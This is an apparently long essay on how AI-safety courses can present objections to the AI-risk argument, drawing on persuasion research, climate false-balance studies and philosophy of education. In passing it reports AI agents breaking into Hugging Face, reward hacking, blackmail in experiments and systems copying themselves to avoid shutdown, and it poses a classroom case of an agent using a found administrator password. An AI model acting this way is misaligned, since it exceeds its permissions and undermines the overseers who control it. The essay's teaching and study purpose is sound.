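The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for institutions to catch up. An AI company can also use its own systems for research long before the rest of the economy adapts to them. This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on slow adoption, but it doesn't affect the argument about controls. Barak writes in boazbarak's Shortform that he wanted to link his students to a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan.

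The most combative of the three is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. It attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly over step 3. Barnett and colleagues object that the book predicts alien motives in systems trained by today's methods, but cites as evidence behaviour such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, which humans also engage in. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

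They also reject the book's comparison with evolution, which produced people who enjoy ice cream although no one could have predicted this from their ancestors' environment. Evolution could influence behaviour only through genes, they argue, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore think training is more like bringing up a child, and children mostly absorb the values around them. Finally, they deny that people will have only one chance to get alignment right. Microsoft, they say, would be hard to shut down but still couldn't conquer the world. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, people can find faults and correct them. This objection also applies to step 5.

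Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two main objections to Barnett and colleagues:

- Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can already describe how a system might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry before one does it. When researchers do produce such behaviour in experiments, critics dismiss it as artificial.
- Whether the motives are alien is beside the point. A superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

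The reply about capability only partly succeeds, because Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. The point about human motives is stronger. If AI systems pick up human drives from human writing, the drive for power may be among them, and step 4 is no safer than before.

Barnett and colleagues themselves named reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming, among the most plausible future risks. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later fits that prediction, but the agents also did harm that OpenAI neither wanted nor foresaw.

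With these texts and Thorstad's, a teacher can now assign an opposing reading for each of the first five steps.

| Step | Reading in favour | Reading against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | *AI 2027* | Landgrebe and Smith, selections |
| 2. Incentives | Carlsmith, on incentives | Dennett, on tools and agents |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Barnett and colleagues |
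| 4. Power-seeking | Bostrom's 2012 paper | Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* |
| 5. Disempowerment | Karnofsky, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Only the pair on step 4 includes a direct response, Thorstad's discussion of Bostrom's paper. On step 3, Cotra compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from flatterers and schemers. Much of the Mechanize essay is about evolution, which her argument doesn't depend on. Students would have to work out which of the essay's points still apply to her argument, and some would need help.

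### Four ways to build disagreement in

Course designers still have to decide what students do with these readings. *AGI Strategy* divides 25 hours into five units, which gives a rough idea of how much time each option would take.

A week of objections, which would take five of the 25 hours, is the easiest design to organise because the teacher can leave the rest of the course unchanged. It is probably also the weakest. If the week comes last, students have spent weeks reasoning from the premises they are now supposed to question, and some doubters may have left. The week also groups objections to quite different steps of the argument, so a student may remember that critics disagree but not what they disagree about. A teacher who has fallen behind, as Barak did, will be tempted to cut it. Holding it in the second week avoids some of these problems, but students then hear objections to an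 argument they barely know.

A course can pair readings for and against each step, so that students meet each objection while the claim is fresh. Half an hour of extra reading for each of the six steps adds three hours, or 12 per cent of the course, unless the teacher removes something. Pairing fails when one text is much weaker or older than the other, as with Grant's pair on chatbots, and it can create false balance on step 2. Students may also read only one text in a pair. For one seminar in January 2026, a university teacher assigned *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* together, but only the team leading the discussion had to read both. Everyone else could choose one, and some presumably chose the one they expected to agree with.

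**A debate with assigned sides.** Princeton's graduate course *AI Safety & Alignment* holds two debate panels a week and bases 35 per cent of the grade on them. Students fill in a form beforehand and choose from suggested readings or propose their own. Preparing for a debate takes several hours, and in a group of eight a single debate could fill most of a meeting. But a student can voice a doubt without presenting it as their own view. The Finnish data scientist who hid her confusion throughout her Cambridge course might have found it easier to speak if someone had told her to argue the sceptical side.

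Debates work badly when the better speaker wins with the worse argument. They also force people to take one of two sides, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent doesn't fit comfortably on either side of the motion "AI will destroy humanity". A motion about one step in the argument, such as "Companies will notice dangerous misalignment before they deploy a system", works better, and students can swap sides halfway through.

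**Stating the other side's view.** Each student writes out the position she rejects, and someone who holds it decides whether the statement is fair. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which judges try to tell the imitator from real believers. This is the only one of the four designs that directly tests whether students have understood their opponents. But informed sceptics willing to judge are scarce, and at ten minutes per statement, a class of 100 students would take up nearly 17 hours of a sceptic's time.

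A facilitator who is already convinced of AI risk would be an easier judge to find, but using one defeats the purpose, since he may accept a caricature of the sceptics' view. Sceptics also disagree with each other. LeCun expects machines to become very intelligent, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think this is impossible, so a student has to state one named person's view. A student can also imitate a view well without understanding it, as when the Finnish student passed for an enthusiast by using the right slang.

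For most introductory courses, the best choice is probably to assign paired readings on steps 3, 4 and 5, then have students write a short statement of the opposing view. A sceptic could write a marking guide listing the points a fair statement must contain, and facilitators could reuse it with every later group. A debate is worth adding if the teacher has time to prepare students properly.

### A sample session on step 4

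*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week AI safety course in Japan. Each three-and-a-half-hour session consists of five minutes on the day's questions, a 100-minute lecture, a ten-minute break, an hour of group work, half an hour of presentations with questions from other groups, and five minutes to finish. In a survey afterwards, 16 of the 19 students who gave valid responses said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's goal for ethics and safety reasoning. But the class's other 16 students gave no valid response, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. The session below is shorter and ends with a test.

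A course can teach the objections in a two-hour discussion session, which suits a group of eight. Beforehand, students read the part of Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental convergence and the sections of Thorstad's paper that reply to it. Half the group reads Thorstad first, so that not everyone starts from Bostrom's framing. The group then discusses the question, "If power is useful for almost any goal, will some AI systems seek enough of it to disempower humanity?"

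1. Students privately write down how likely they think it is, and why (5 minutes).
2. The facilitator recalls Thorstad's three claims: that power is useful, that many agents will seek it, and that many will seek enough to disempower humanity. Students look for the passage in Bostrom that comes closest to each (25 minutes).
3. In two groups of four, students prepare the case for one answer to the question. The facilitator assigns the sides (30 minutes).
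4. Each group presents its case and answers questions from the other (30 minutes).
5. Students take the check of understanding (25 minutes).
6. They return to their first answers and note what, if anything, they would change (5 minutes).

For the check, each student reads an invented case. A company tells an AI agent to book cheap train tickets. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to unlock a staff discount, books the tickets and stops. The student must say which of the three claims the case supports and how it would have to change to support the others.

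In a good answer, the student explains that the password was useful for the agent's goal, as the first claim predicts, and that the agent's pursuit of it is one instance of the second. The case doesn't support the third claim, because the agent took what it needed and stopped. If the agent had kept collecting passwords after booking the tickets, and had hidden them from the company, the case would start to be relevant to the third claim, though the agent would still be far from disempowering anyone. Students miss the distinction between the claims if they write either that the agent "sought power, so Bostrom is right" or that it "only wanted a discount, so there is nothing to worry about".

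Each student then writes about 100 words defending the answer they find less convincing. A fair defense of Thorstad's side has to say that an agent can find power useful and still hold back because it cares about other things. A fair defense of the opposing side should say that for some goals, more resources always help, and that developers may not know whether a system's restraint will last once it becomes much more capable.

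A chatbot could write either statement in seconds, so the facilitator picks two students at random to explain theirs aloud. Grant uses this rule for all written work in his course. The student outlines her main ideas largely from memory and takes questions, and she passes if she can explain what she wrote. Students who would find that too stressful can do it privately. A student who fails there may have to do a new assignment under supervision, but in a free course with no grades the facilitator can ask her to reread the text and try again the following week.

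## What does hearing both sides do to an audience?

One organiser may worry that adding Thorstad's paper to a reading list will make students stop taking AI risk seriously, while another may hope that including objections will make students trust the course more. Psychologists have tested both ideas on other subjects since the Second World War by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also report opposing arguments. The results suggest that it matters whether the speaker answers those arguments or only mentions them, but the differences are small.

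### From army radio to meta-analysis

In early 1945 the US Army worried that soldiers would expect a quick victory over Japan once Germany surrendered. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues made two radio programmes arguing that the war would last at least two more years. One gave only the reasons to expect a long war, and the other also mentioned Japan's weaknesses. On average, the two programmes changed soldiers' estimates by about the same amount. The two-sided programme worked better on men who had expected a short war and on men who had finished high school. The one-sided programme worked better on men who already expected a long war and on men with less schooling.

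These results do not show clearly whether BlueDot Impact should present one side or both. Many of its applicants already worry about AI, which favours a one-sided course, but presumably many are also well educated, which favours a two-sided one.

Researchers later pooled many such experiments in meta-analyses and found that two kinds of "two-sided" message had different effects. A refutational message answers the objections it reports, while a non-refutational one only mentions them. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, checked this finding with 17 new messages. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational ones. A later meta-analysis found the same order outside advertising. Audiences also found refutational messages more credible than one-sided ones, but merely mentioning objections did not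 make a speaker more credible.

The effects are small, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to present both sides. They found statistically significant differences, but concluded that the choice makes little difference on average and that persuaders can't count on it in a particular case. For illustration, a correlation of 0.1, which researchers usually call small, is roughly the difference between persuading 45 people in 100 and persuading 55. That might matter to a campaign with a million viewers, but a facilitator with eight students wouldn't notice it.

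Organisers seem to have little reason to fear that a fair account of the objections would ruin the case for AI risk, or to hope that it would win over a sceptical audience.

### Answering an objection and mentioning it

If a speaker says, "Some people think we could just switch a dangerous system off," and moves on, a listener who had never thought of this now has a reason to doubt step 5 and no answer to the objection. If the speaker adds that a system might copy itself to other computers first, the listener has an answer to remember. She may also conclude that the speaker has thought about the other side. Either effect could plausibly explain why the second version persuades more people, but measuring only how far people were persuaded doesn't show which one was responsible.

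Hearing an objection answered may also make a belief last longer. A few years after Hovland's experiment, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis gave students either a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. The two versions were about equally persuasive at first. A week later, some of the students heard the opposite case. Most of those who had heard the one-sided talk then gave up the view, while most of those who had heard the two-sided talk kept it.

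In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing a weakened counterargument can protect a belief much as a vaccine protects against disease, and he called this inoculation. On his account, the listener learns that others can attack her belief and practises defending it, so a stronger attack later has less effect on her. McGuire mostly tested beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. More recently, experimenters have found that warning people about misleading arguments on climate change before they see them can protect their belief in the scientific consensus.

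Inoculation should make teachers uneasy because it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A facilitator might tell a group that LeCun thinks AI is safe because machines will always be stupid, then easily refute that claim. Students who later came across his real argument, that engineers can design systems without a drive to dominate, might dismiss it because they thought they had already heard it refuted. They would then be harder to persuade than people who had never heard of LeCun.

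An explainer that answers every objection, as 80,000 Hours does, uses the form that the meta-analyses found most persuasive. Its author may have chosen that form to be fair, but a skilled campaigner would choose it too. Assigning a sceptic's own text without a reply is closer to a non-refutational message and would probably persuade fewer students of the danger, which is a drawback only if the aim is to persuade them.

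### One expert from each side

Hearing two experts disagree can also change what people think about experts in general. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this in four online experiments. In the last one, he showed each participant one of four statements about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

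The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Although all participants could see the exact percentages, those who read the paired comments on these statements perceived much less agreement among the economists than other participants did. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

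The other two statements divided the panel. For example, 38 per cent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent disagreed. The paired comments made little difference here, probably because they reflected the panel's views fairly accurately.

In the other three experiments, participants estimated films' overall review scores from a count of good, mixed and bad reviews. Showing participants excerpts from the best and worst reviews as well made them slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics loved from films that divided critics. The effect was largest when Koehler made participants rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. Those participants' estimates for the films critics loved averaged 84 out of 100, compared with 89 among people who saw only the counts.

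A teacher who pairs readings on step 4, where informed people are divided, is therefore less likely to create false balance than one who pairs them on step 2. The teacher can't copy the experiment's best feature, its panel vote, because no expert panel has voted on the six steps. Koehler also chose subjects that few people feel strongly about, and he mainly measured what participants thought the experts believed, not what they came to believe themselves.

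Telling people where most experts stand may reduce the distortion. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which telling readers the expert consensus made them give less weight to people who deny climate change. This fits Koehler's results if knowing the consensus weakens, but doesn't remove, the effect of presenting a dissenter alongside the majority view.

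### Which AI messages people prefer

Research on AI messages has mostly compared one warning with another. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and two partner organisations tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

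The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was among the bottom two themes for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

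Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test can't show this, because it only ranks messages. If all 18 had moved people to act, one theme would still have come last. The researchers didn't measure respondents' beliefs before and after, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than signing a petition. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own work, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

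The explanation for the result is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers that don't affect their own lives. But respondents may have thought extinction was less likely than losing their jobs. A campaigner could use the ranking to choose a subject, though critics of message testing point out drawbacks to doing so. But the ranking doesn't help a course designer decide whether to include Thorstad, because the test did not compare a warning alone with the same warning plus an objection.

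The three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier come closer to measuring an effect, because they compared what people believed after reading different headlines. But the headlines differed in subject, and the experiments didn't test what happens when someone who reads an alarming headline also hears from a sceptic.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Soares could reply, so this was closer to a refutational message than to a debate between equals.

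*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey by Kestin and Soares, compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most did not change their answer, but 29 people raised theirs and six lowered it. Respondents were also more confident afterwards.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate after the event and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

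The objections didn't stop newcomers from becoming more worried, but the survey can't show whether they made the talk more or less persuasive. It had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard Soares without Kestin's questions. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise among those who remained would be higher than the rise across the whole audience. Soares also co-wrote the paper.

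### Eight weeks with the other side

The longest of these attempts to make people hear opposing views on AI risk involved participants who already had firm opinions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which Open Philanthropy funded. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

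Each participant had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for a "crux", a question about the near future whose answer would change their minds about the long-term danger. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most attended sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than three times the length of *AGI Strategy*, and the median worried participant spent 31.

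The researchers asked everyone to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which billions of people live without power would not qualify.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
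| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even these small changes didn't all come from the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. They also agreed on much of step 1. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the median worried participant expected this around 2045. The sceptics also tended to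 think that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps.

Several sceptics regarded a 1 per cent risk as high. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent to very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, while the worried group gave 40 per cent. A student who learned only the figures for 2100 might think the sceptics saw nothing to worry about.

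One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. Repeating the exercise after the break-in at Hugging Face would test this.

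Researchers in other fields also seldom convert one another this way. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of them had learned when each theory applied, which is useful even if nobody switches sides.

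The forecasting project gives organisers a reason not to expect two well-informed people to agree after a few good discussions. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because the institute deliberately chose participants who disagreed strongly, whereas the newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates after an hour. If beginners are easier to persuade, the content of a first course matters more than what an expert reads later.

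### A trial of one-sided and two-sided courses

None of these studies compares a one-sided AI risk course with a two-sided one. Such a trial would need three versions of the same course:

- **One-sided:** students read the case for each step of the argument.
- **Answered objections:** they also read the main objections, each with a reply by someone who accepts the argument.
- **Sceptics' own texts:** they read essays such as Thorstad's, and the course doesn't have the last word.

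All three versions should take the same number of hours, with background reading added to the shorter ones. Otherwise a two-sided version might do better only because students worked longer. Sceptics should check the objections in the second version, so that the trial doesn't test a caricature of them. Organisers would tell applicants that several versions exist, then assign each discussion group to one at random. They would also assign facilitators at random, since an enthusiastic facilitator could matter more than the readings.

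Students would estimate how likely each of the six steps is before they learned which version they would get. At the end, they would make these estimates again, estimate how far experts agree on each step, and write a short statement of the view they reject. Markers who didn't know which version a student had taken would grade the statements. The organisers would also have to follow up with everyone who dropped out, so that they didn't mistake the loss of doubters for persuasion.

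To test inoculation, half the students in each version, again chosen at random, would watch a good talk by a sceptic three months later, and then everyone would answer the questions again. If students who had read answered objections barely reacted to the talk, the written statements would help to explain why. Students who resist the sceptic have probably understood his argument if they can state it fairly, but may only have learned to dismiss him if they get it wrong.

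The trial would have to be large. Suppose students' estimates for step 4 have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the organisers want to detect an average difference of 5 points between two versions. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it, they would need about 392 students per version if students' answers were independent. But students in the same group influence one another, and if that produced a correlation of 0.05 between answers within groups of eight, the number would rise by 35 per cent to about 530, or 67 groups per version. Three versions would then need roughly 1,600 students, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

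That is far too many for a university reading group, but BlueDot Impact is large enough to spread the trial over several rounds. It could start more cheaply with its 90-minute beginners' course. If people took that course on their own, it could assign them individually and would need about 1,200 people. The results might not carry over to a 25-hour course, but the participants would be the people who know least about the subject.

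## Do advocates owe their audience balance?

Even if a trial showed that one-sided courses persuade more people, organisers would still have to decide whether running them is fair. Most people expect more balance from a lecturer than from someone handing out leaflets, but there are reasonable arguments for and against expecting it in leaflets too.

### The case for one-sided advocacy

A campaigner might argue like this:

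1. Audiences know that a campaign takes a side, so they can discount what it tells them.
2. Its opponents have enough money and access to the press to reply.
3. When one side has much better evidence, equal time misleads people.
4. So a campaigner who says nothing false has no duty to present the other side.

People can discount for a campaign's bias only if they recognise it as a campaign. This is easy with a protester's leaflet but harder with a documentary whose director seems to be finding things out as he goes. In a footnote to her review of *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt reports that Tristan Harris approached the film's producers about generative AI after ChatGPT appeared, and that watching his talk *The AI Dilemma* led them to choose AI as their next subject. Most cinema-goers probably didn't know that Harris, who appears in the film as a voice from the middle ground, had helped to inspire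 it.

The campaigner's opponents have money, and a Reuters Institute review of research found that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI. But having partisan campaigns on both sides does not necessarily make the debate fair. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Donald Trump back super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited sums. The super PACs accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These accusations are about policy and motives, so a voter could hear both campaigns without learning why Thorstad doubts that AI systems would go to extremes to get power. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

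### The case against

Critics of one-sided advocacy can reply that newcomers cannot fill in what a campaigner leaves out. Someone who has bought cars before knows roughly what a car advert omits and can ask about repairs, but a newcomer to AI risk may suspect that a video is biased without knowing which of the six steps to doubt. The newcomer might then believe all of it, or dismiss all of it, including the parts supported by good evidence.

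Audiences may also stop trusting a campaigner when they discover what he left out. The experiment on Soviet bombs showed that one-sided persuasion can lose its effect when people hear the other case, though it did not measure trust. Overconfident claims carry a similar risk. According to Weiss-Blatt, the protest group Stop AI once warned on its website of doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 calculations, and later dropped the claim. Training dozens of current models took over 100 times as many calculations. Anyone who remembers that warning has a reason to doubt the group's next one. If Stop AI had said that the threshold was a guess and that many researchers disagreed, it would have had less to retract.

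Advocates may even come to believe their own simplifications. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told an audience of video creators that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," which is simple but accurately reports his view. In *The AI Doc*, however, he says that Anthropic's model learned blackmail "on its own". Nothing suggests that he has forgotten how the experiment worked, but someone who repeats the short version for years hears few corrections, and a newcomer who learns only that version may later teach it to others. This objection is plausible but has less evidence behind it than the other two.

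These objections support telling people that a dispute exists and where to read about it, which takes a sentence. None of them requires a campaigner to give opponents half the time, so most are compatible with the argument that equal time misleads.

### What happened in climate reporting

The best-known evidence that balance can mislead comes from American newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 news stories on global warming from four leading papers between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. In 53 per cent of the 340, reporters gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural changes explained all of the warming. In another 35 per cent, they reported both views but stressed human causes, which came closest to what climate scientists thought. The rest were split almost evenly between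 stories that stressed doubts about human causes and stories that gave only the case for them.

In 1988 and 1989 most climate stories stressed human causes. Balanced stories became the norm from 1990, when the subject grew more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff do not attribute the balance to reporters' own politics. A journalist who has no time to check a scientific claim can make the story look fair by quoting somebody on each side. Interest groups could exploit this habit. A draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, leaked to the press in 1998, proposed a media budget of $600,000 and would have measured success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

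Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 stories on what to do about warming. In 78 per cent, reporters gave roughly equal attention to urgent, compulsory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. The researchers counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for urgent action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, objects that this confuses what scientists have found with what people ought to do. Physicists can show that burning coal warms the planet, but whether a government should ban coal also depends on costs and on what voters value.

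Maxwell Boykoff had already made the same distinction himself in a 2008 article. He criticised a debate moderator for asking presidential candidates, in a single question, whether climate change was a serious threat and whether humans caused it. Scientists agreed about the cause, he wrote, but the seriousness of the threat was a judgement that people could legitimately debate.

Coverage has also improved. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. They judged 90 per cent of the 2,662 relevant articles accurate about human causes and found false balance in about 6 per cent. They complain that other researchers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem.

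### Both camps claim the better evidence

Weiss-Blatt applies the false balance argument to *The AI Doc*. People who warn of an AI catastrophe make much the same complaint when a panel lets someone dismiss their case by saying that people once feared trains and electricity too. Both sides assume that the evidence favours them, but the false balance argument can't establish that.

Each camp can also find experts to cite. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, without naming a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A campaigner could reply with AI Impacts's latest survey, though the two don't conflict, since a danger can be serious without being imminent. From that survey alone, an editor could accurately report either that most of the researchers think extinction or something similar is unlikely, or that half of them see at least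 a 10% chance of it. The editor's choice would affect which panel looked balanced.

Before anyone could fairly accuse an editor of false balance about AI, the two sides would have to agree on several things:

- **The claim.** Many more people accept that AI could disempower humanity than that it will. The claim must also be separate from any policy, such as a pause, or they will repeat the mistake in the 2004 climate paper.
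- **The experts.** Machine learning researchers know how companies train models. On step 5, people who study governments and economies may know more about whether anyone could stop a dangerous system.
- **How much agreement is enough.** McAllister and colleagues cite studies in which 97 per cent of relevant scientists accepted that humans contribute to climate change. Nothing close to that exists for steps 3 to 5, in either direction.
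- **What the agreement rests on.** Climate scientists can point to decades of measurements. Researchers who estimate the chance of an AI takeover are mostly using judgement, so even a large majority would be weaker evidence.

The Columbia Journalism Review has suggested that the debate among experts itself makes AI an existential question for journalists. This is a good reason to report the debate, but not a reason to favour either side.

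### When can a teacher treat a question as settled?

Philosophers of education have long argued about when a teacher may present one answer as correct. Disagreement alone is not enough reason to treat a question as open. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, and no history teacher should treat that as unsettled.

In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand defended a stricter rule, the epistemic criterion, under which a teacher should treat a question as open only when more than one answer is reasonable. When the evidence leaves only one reasonable answer, Hand argues, the teacher should try to persuade students that it is true, which he calls directive teaching.

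Hand gave two arguments for the rule. If teachers stay neutral when the evidence is decisive, students will learn that evidence doesn't settle what to believe. If teachers persuade students when the evidence is not decisive, they must have used something besides evidence, which is indoctrination. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects both. Students whose teacher stays neutral may think she wants them to work out the answer themselves. And someone can accept a claim for good reasons even though other people reasonably reject it. So a student who finds Carlsmith's report convincing has not necessarily been indoctrinated, even if step 4 is an open question.

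Tillson nevertheless defends the rule for claims on which being wrong would be costly, which he calls momentous. If only doctors knew that smoking caused cancer, they would have a duty to tell smokers without waiting to be asked. Few things could be more momentous than human extinction, which is a good reason to include step 4 in a course. But the doctors' duty depends on their knowing that smoking causes cancer, and nobody knows that AI will disempower humanity, so high stakes don't justify presenting step 4 as true. Tillson thinks the harm in doing so is that students become more confident than they should be.

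Other philosophers have proposed different approaches:

- Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think that for some political questions, a teacher should ask whether there is a live public dispute.
- Warnick and Smith favour "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which view she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons and asks students to consider why she might be wrong.
- Maughn Gregory wants teachers to direct how students reason and check evidence, and to leave the conclusions to them.

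These approaches can be tried on two claims. One is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which the companies and outside investigators all accept. The other is that some AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity.

| Approach | Agents broke into Hugging Face | AI systems will seek to disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as open whatever people dispute | True, until enough people deny it | Open |
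| Hand's epistemic criterion | True | Open |
| Look for a live political dispute | True | Unclear, since politicians mostly argue about rules for AI |
| Soft-directive teaching | Teacher gives her view and invites doubts | Teacher gives her view and invites doubts |
| Direct only the reasoning | Students examine the investigators' evidence | Students ask what evidence would count |

Hand's rule gives the most useful answers because it separates the two claims for the right reason. Tillson objects that soft-directive teaching would have students hear the same tone about whether dinosaurs existed and about how they died out. A facilitator who says "I think so, but I might be wrong" about both AI claims would sound honest, but she would likewise suggest that they are equally certain. She could avoid this by saying how confident she is about each.

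Applying Hand's rule still takes judgement. A committed supporter may sincerely think no reasonable person rejects step 4, so it would help her to ask an informed sceptic before deciding. Hand's critics also object more generally. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. Hand surveyed the objections in *Revisited* (2026) and answered one he calls the "value worry".

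Calling a question open is also not enough if the readings lead students to one answer. Hess and McAvoy describe a teacher who asked his class to deliberate on whether American interrogators should use torture. He later realised that his materials had steered students towards saying no. Many people would agree with that answer, but Hess and McAvoy thought he was wrong to steer a discussion he had presented as open. A course that calls step 4 an open question but assigns only readings that support it makes the same mistake.

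In *Should teachers of controversial issues disclose their opinions* (2014), a university teacher explains that disclosing a view could give students the false impression that the teacher considers the question settled. A facilitator who gives her own opinion on AI risk too early might create the same impression. If her job advert asked for "commitment to the mission", she can't easily hide that opinion, so she has more need to include a sceptic's text.

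### Can alarming rhetoric lead to violence?

Some critics think one-sided warnings about an AI apocalypse can make violence more likely, as well as mislead the public. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it.

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and that his statements renouncing non-violence made the member fear he might get a weapon and use it against AI developers. On 21 November Kirchner missed a court hearing, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alert about a threat to its staff. The police were still looking for him in early December. A year earlier, he had said on a podcast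 that his criminal record didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. Weiss-Blatt, who collected the reports, links the threat to the group's beliefs.

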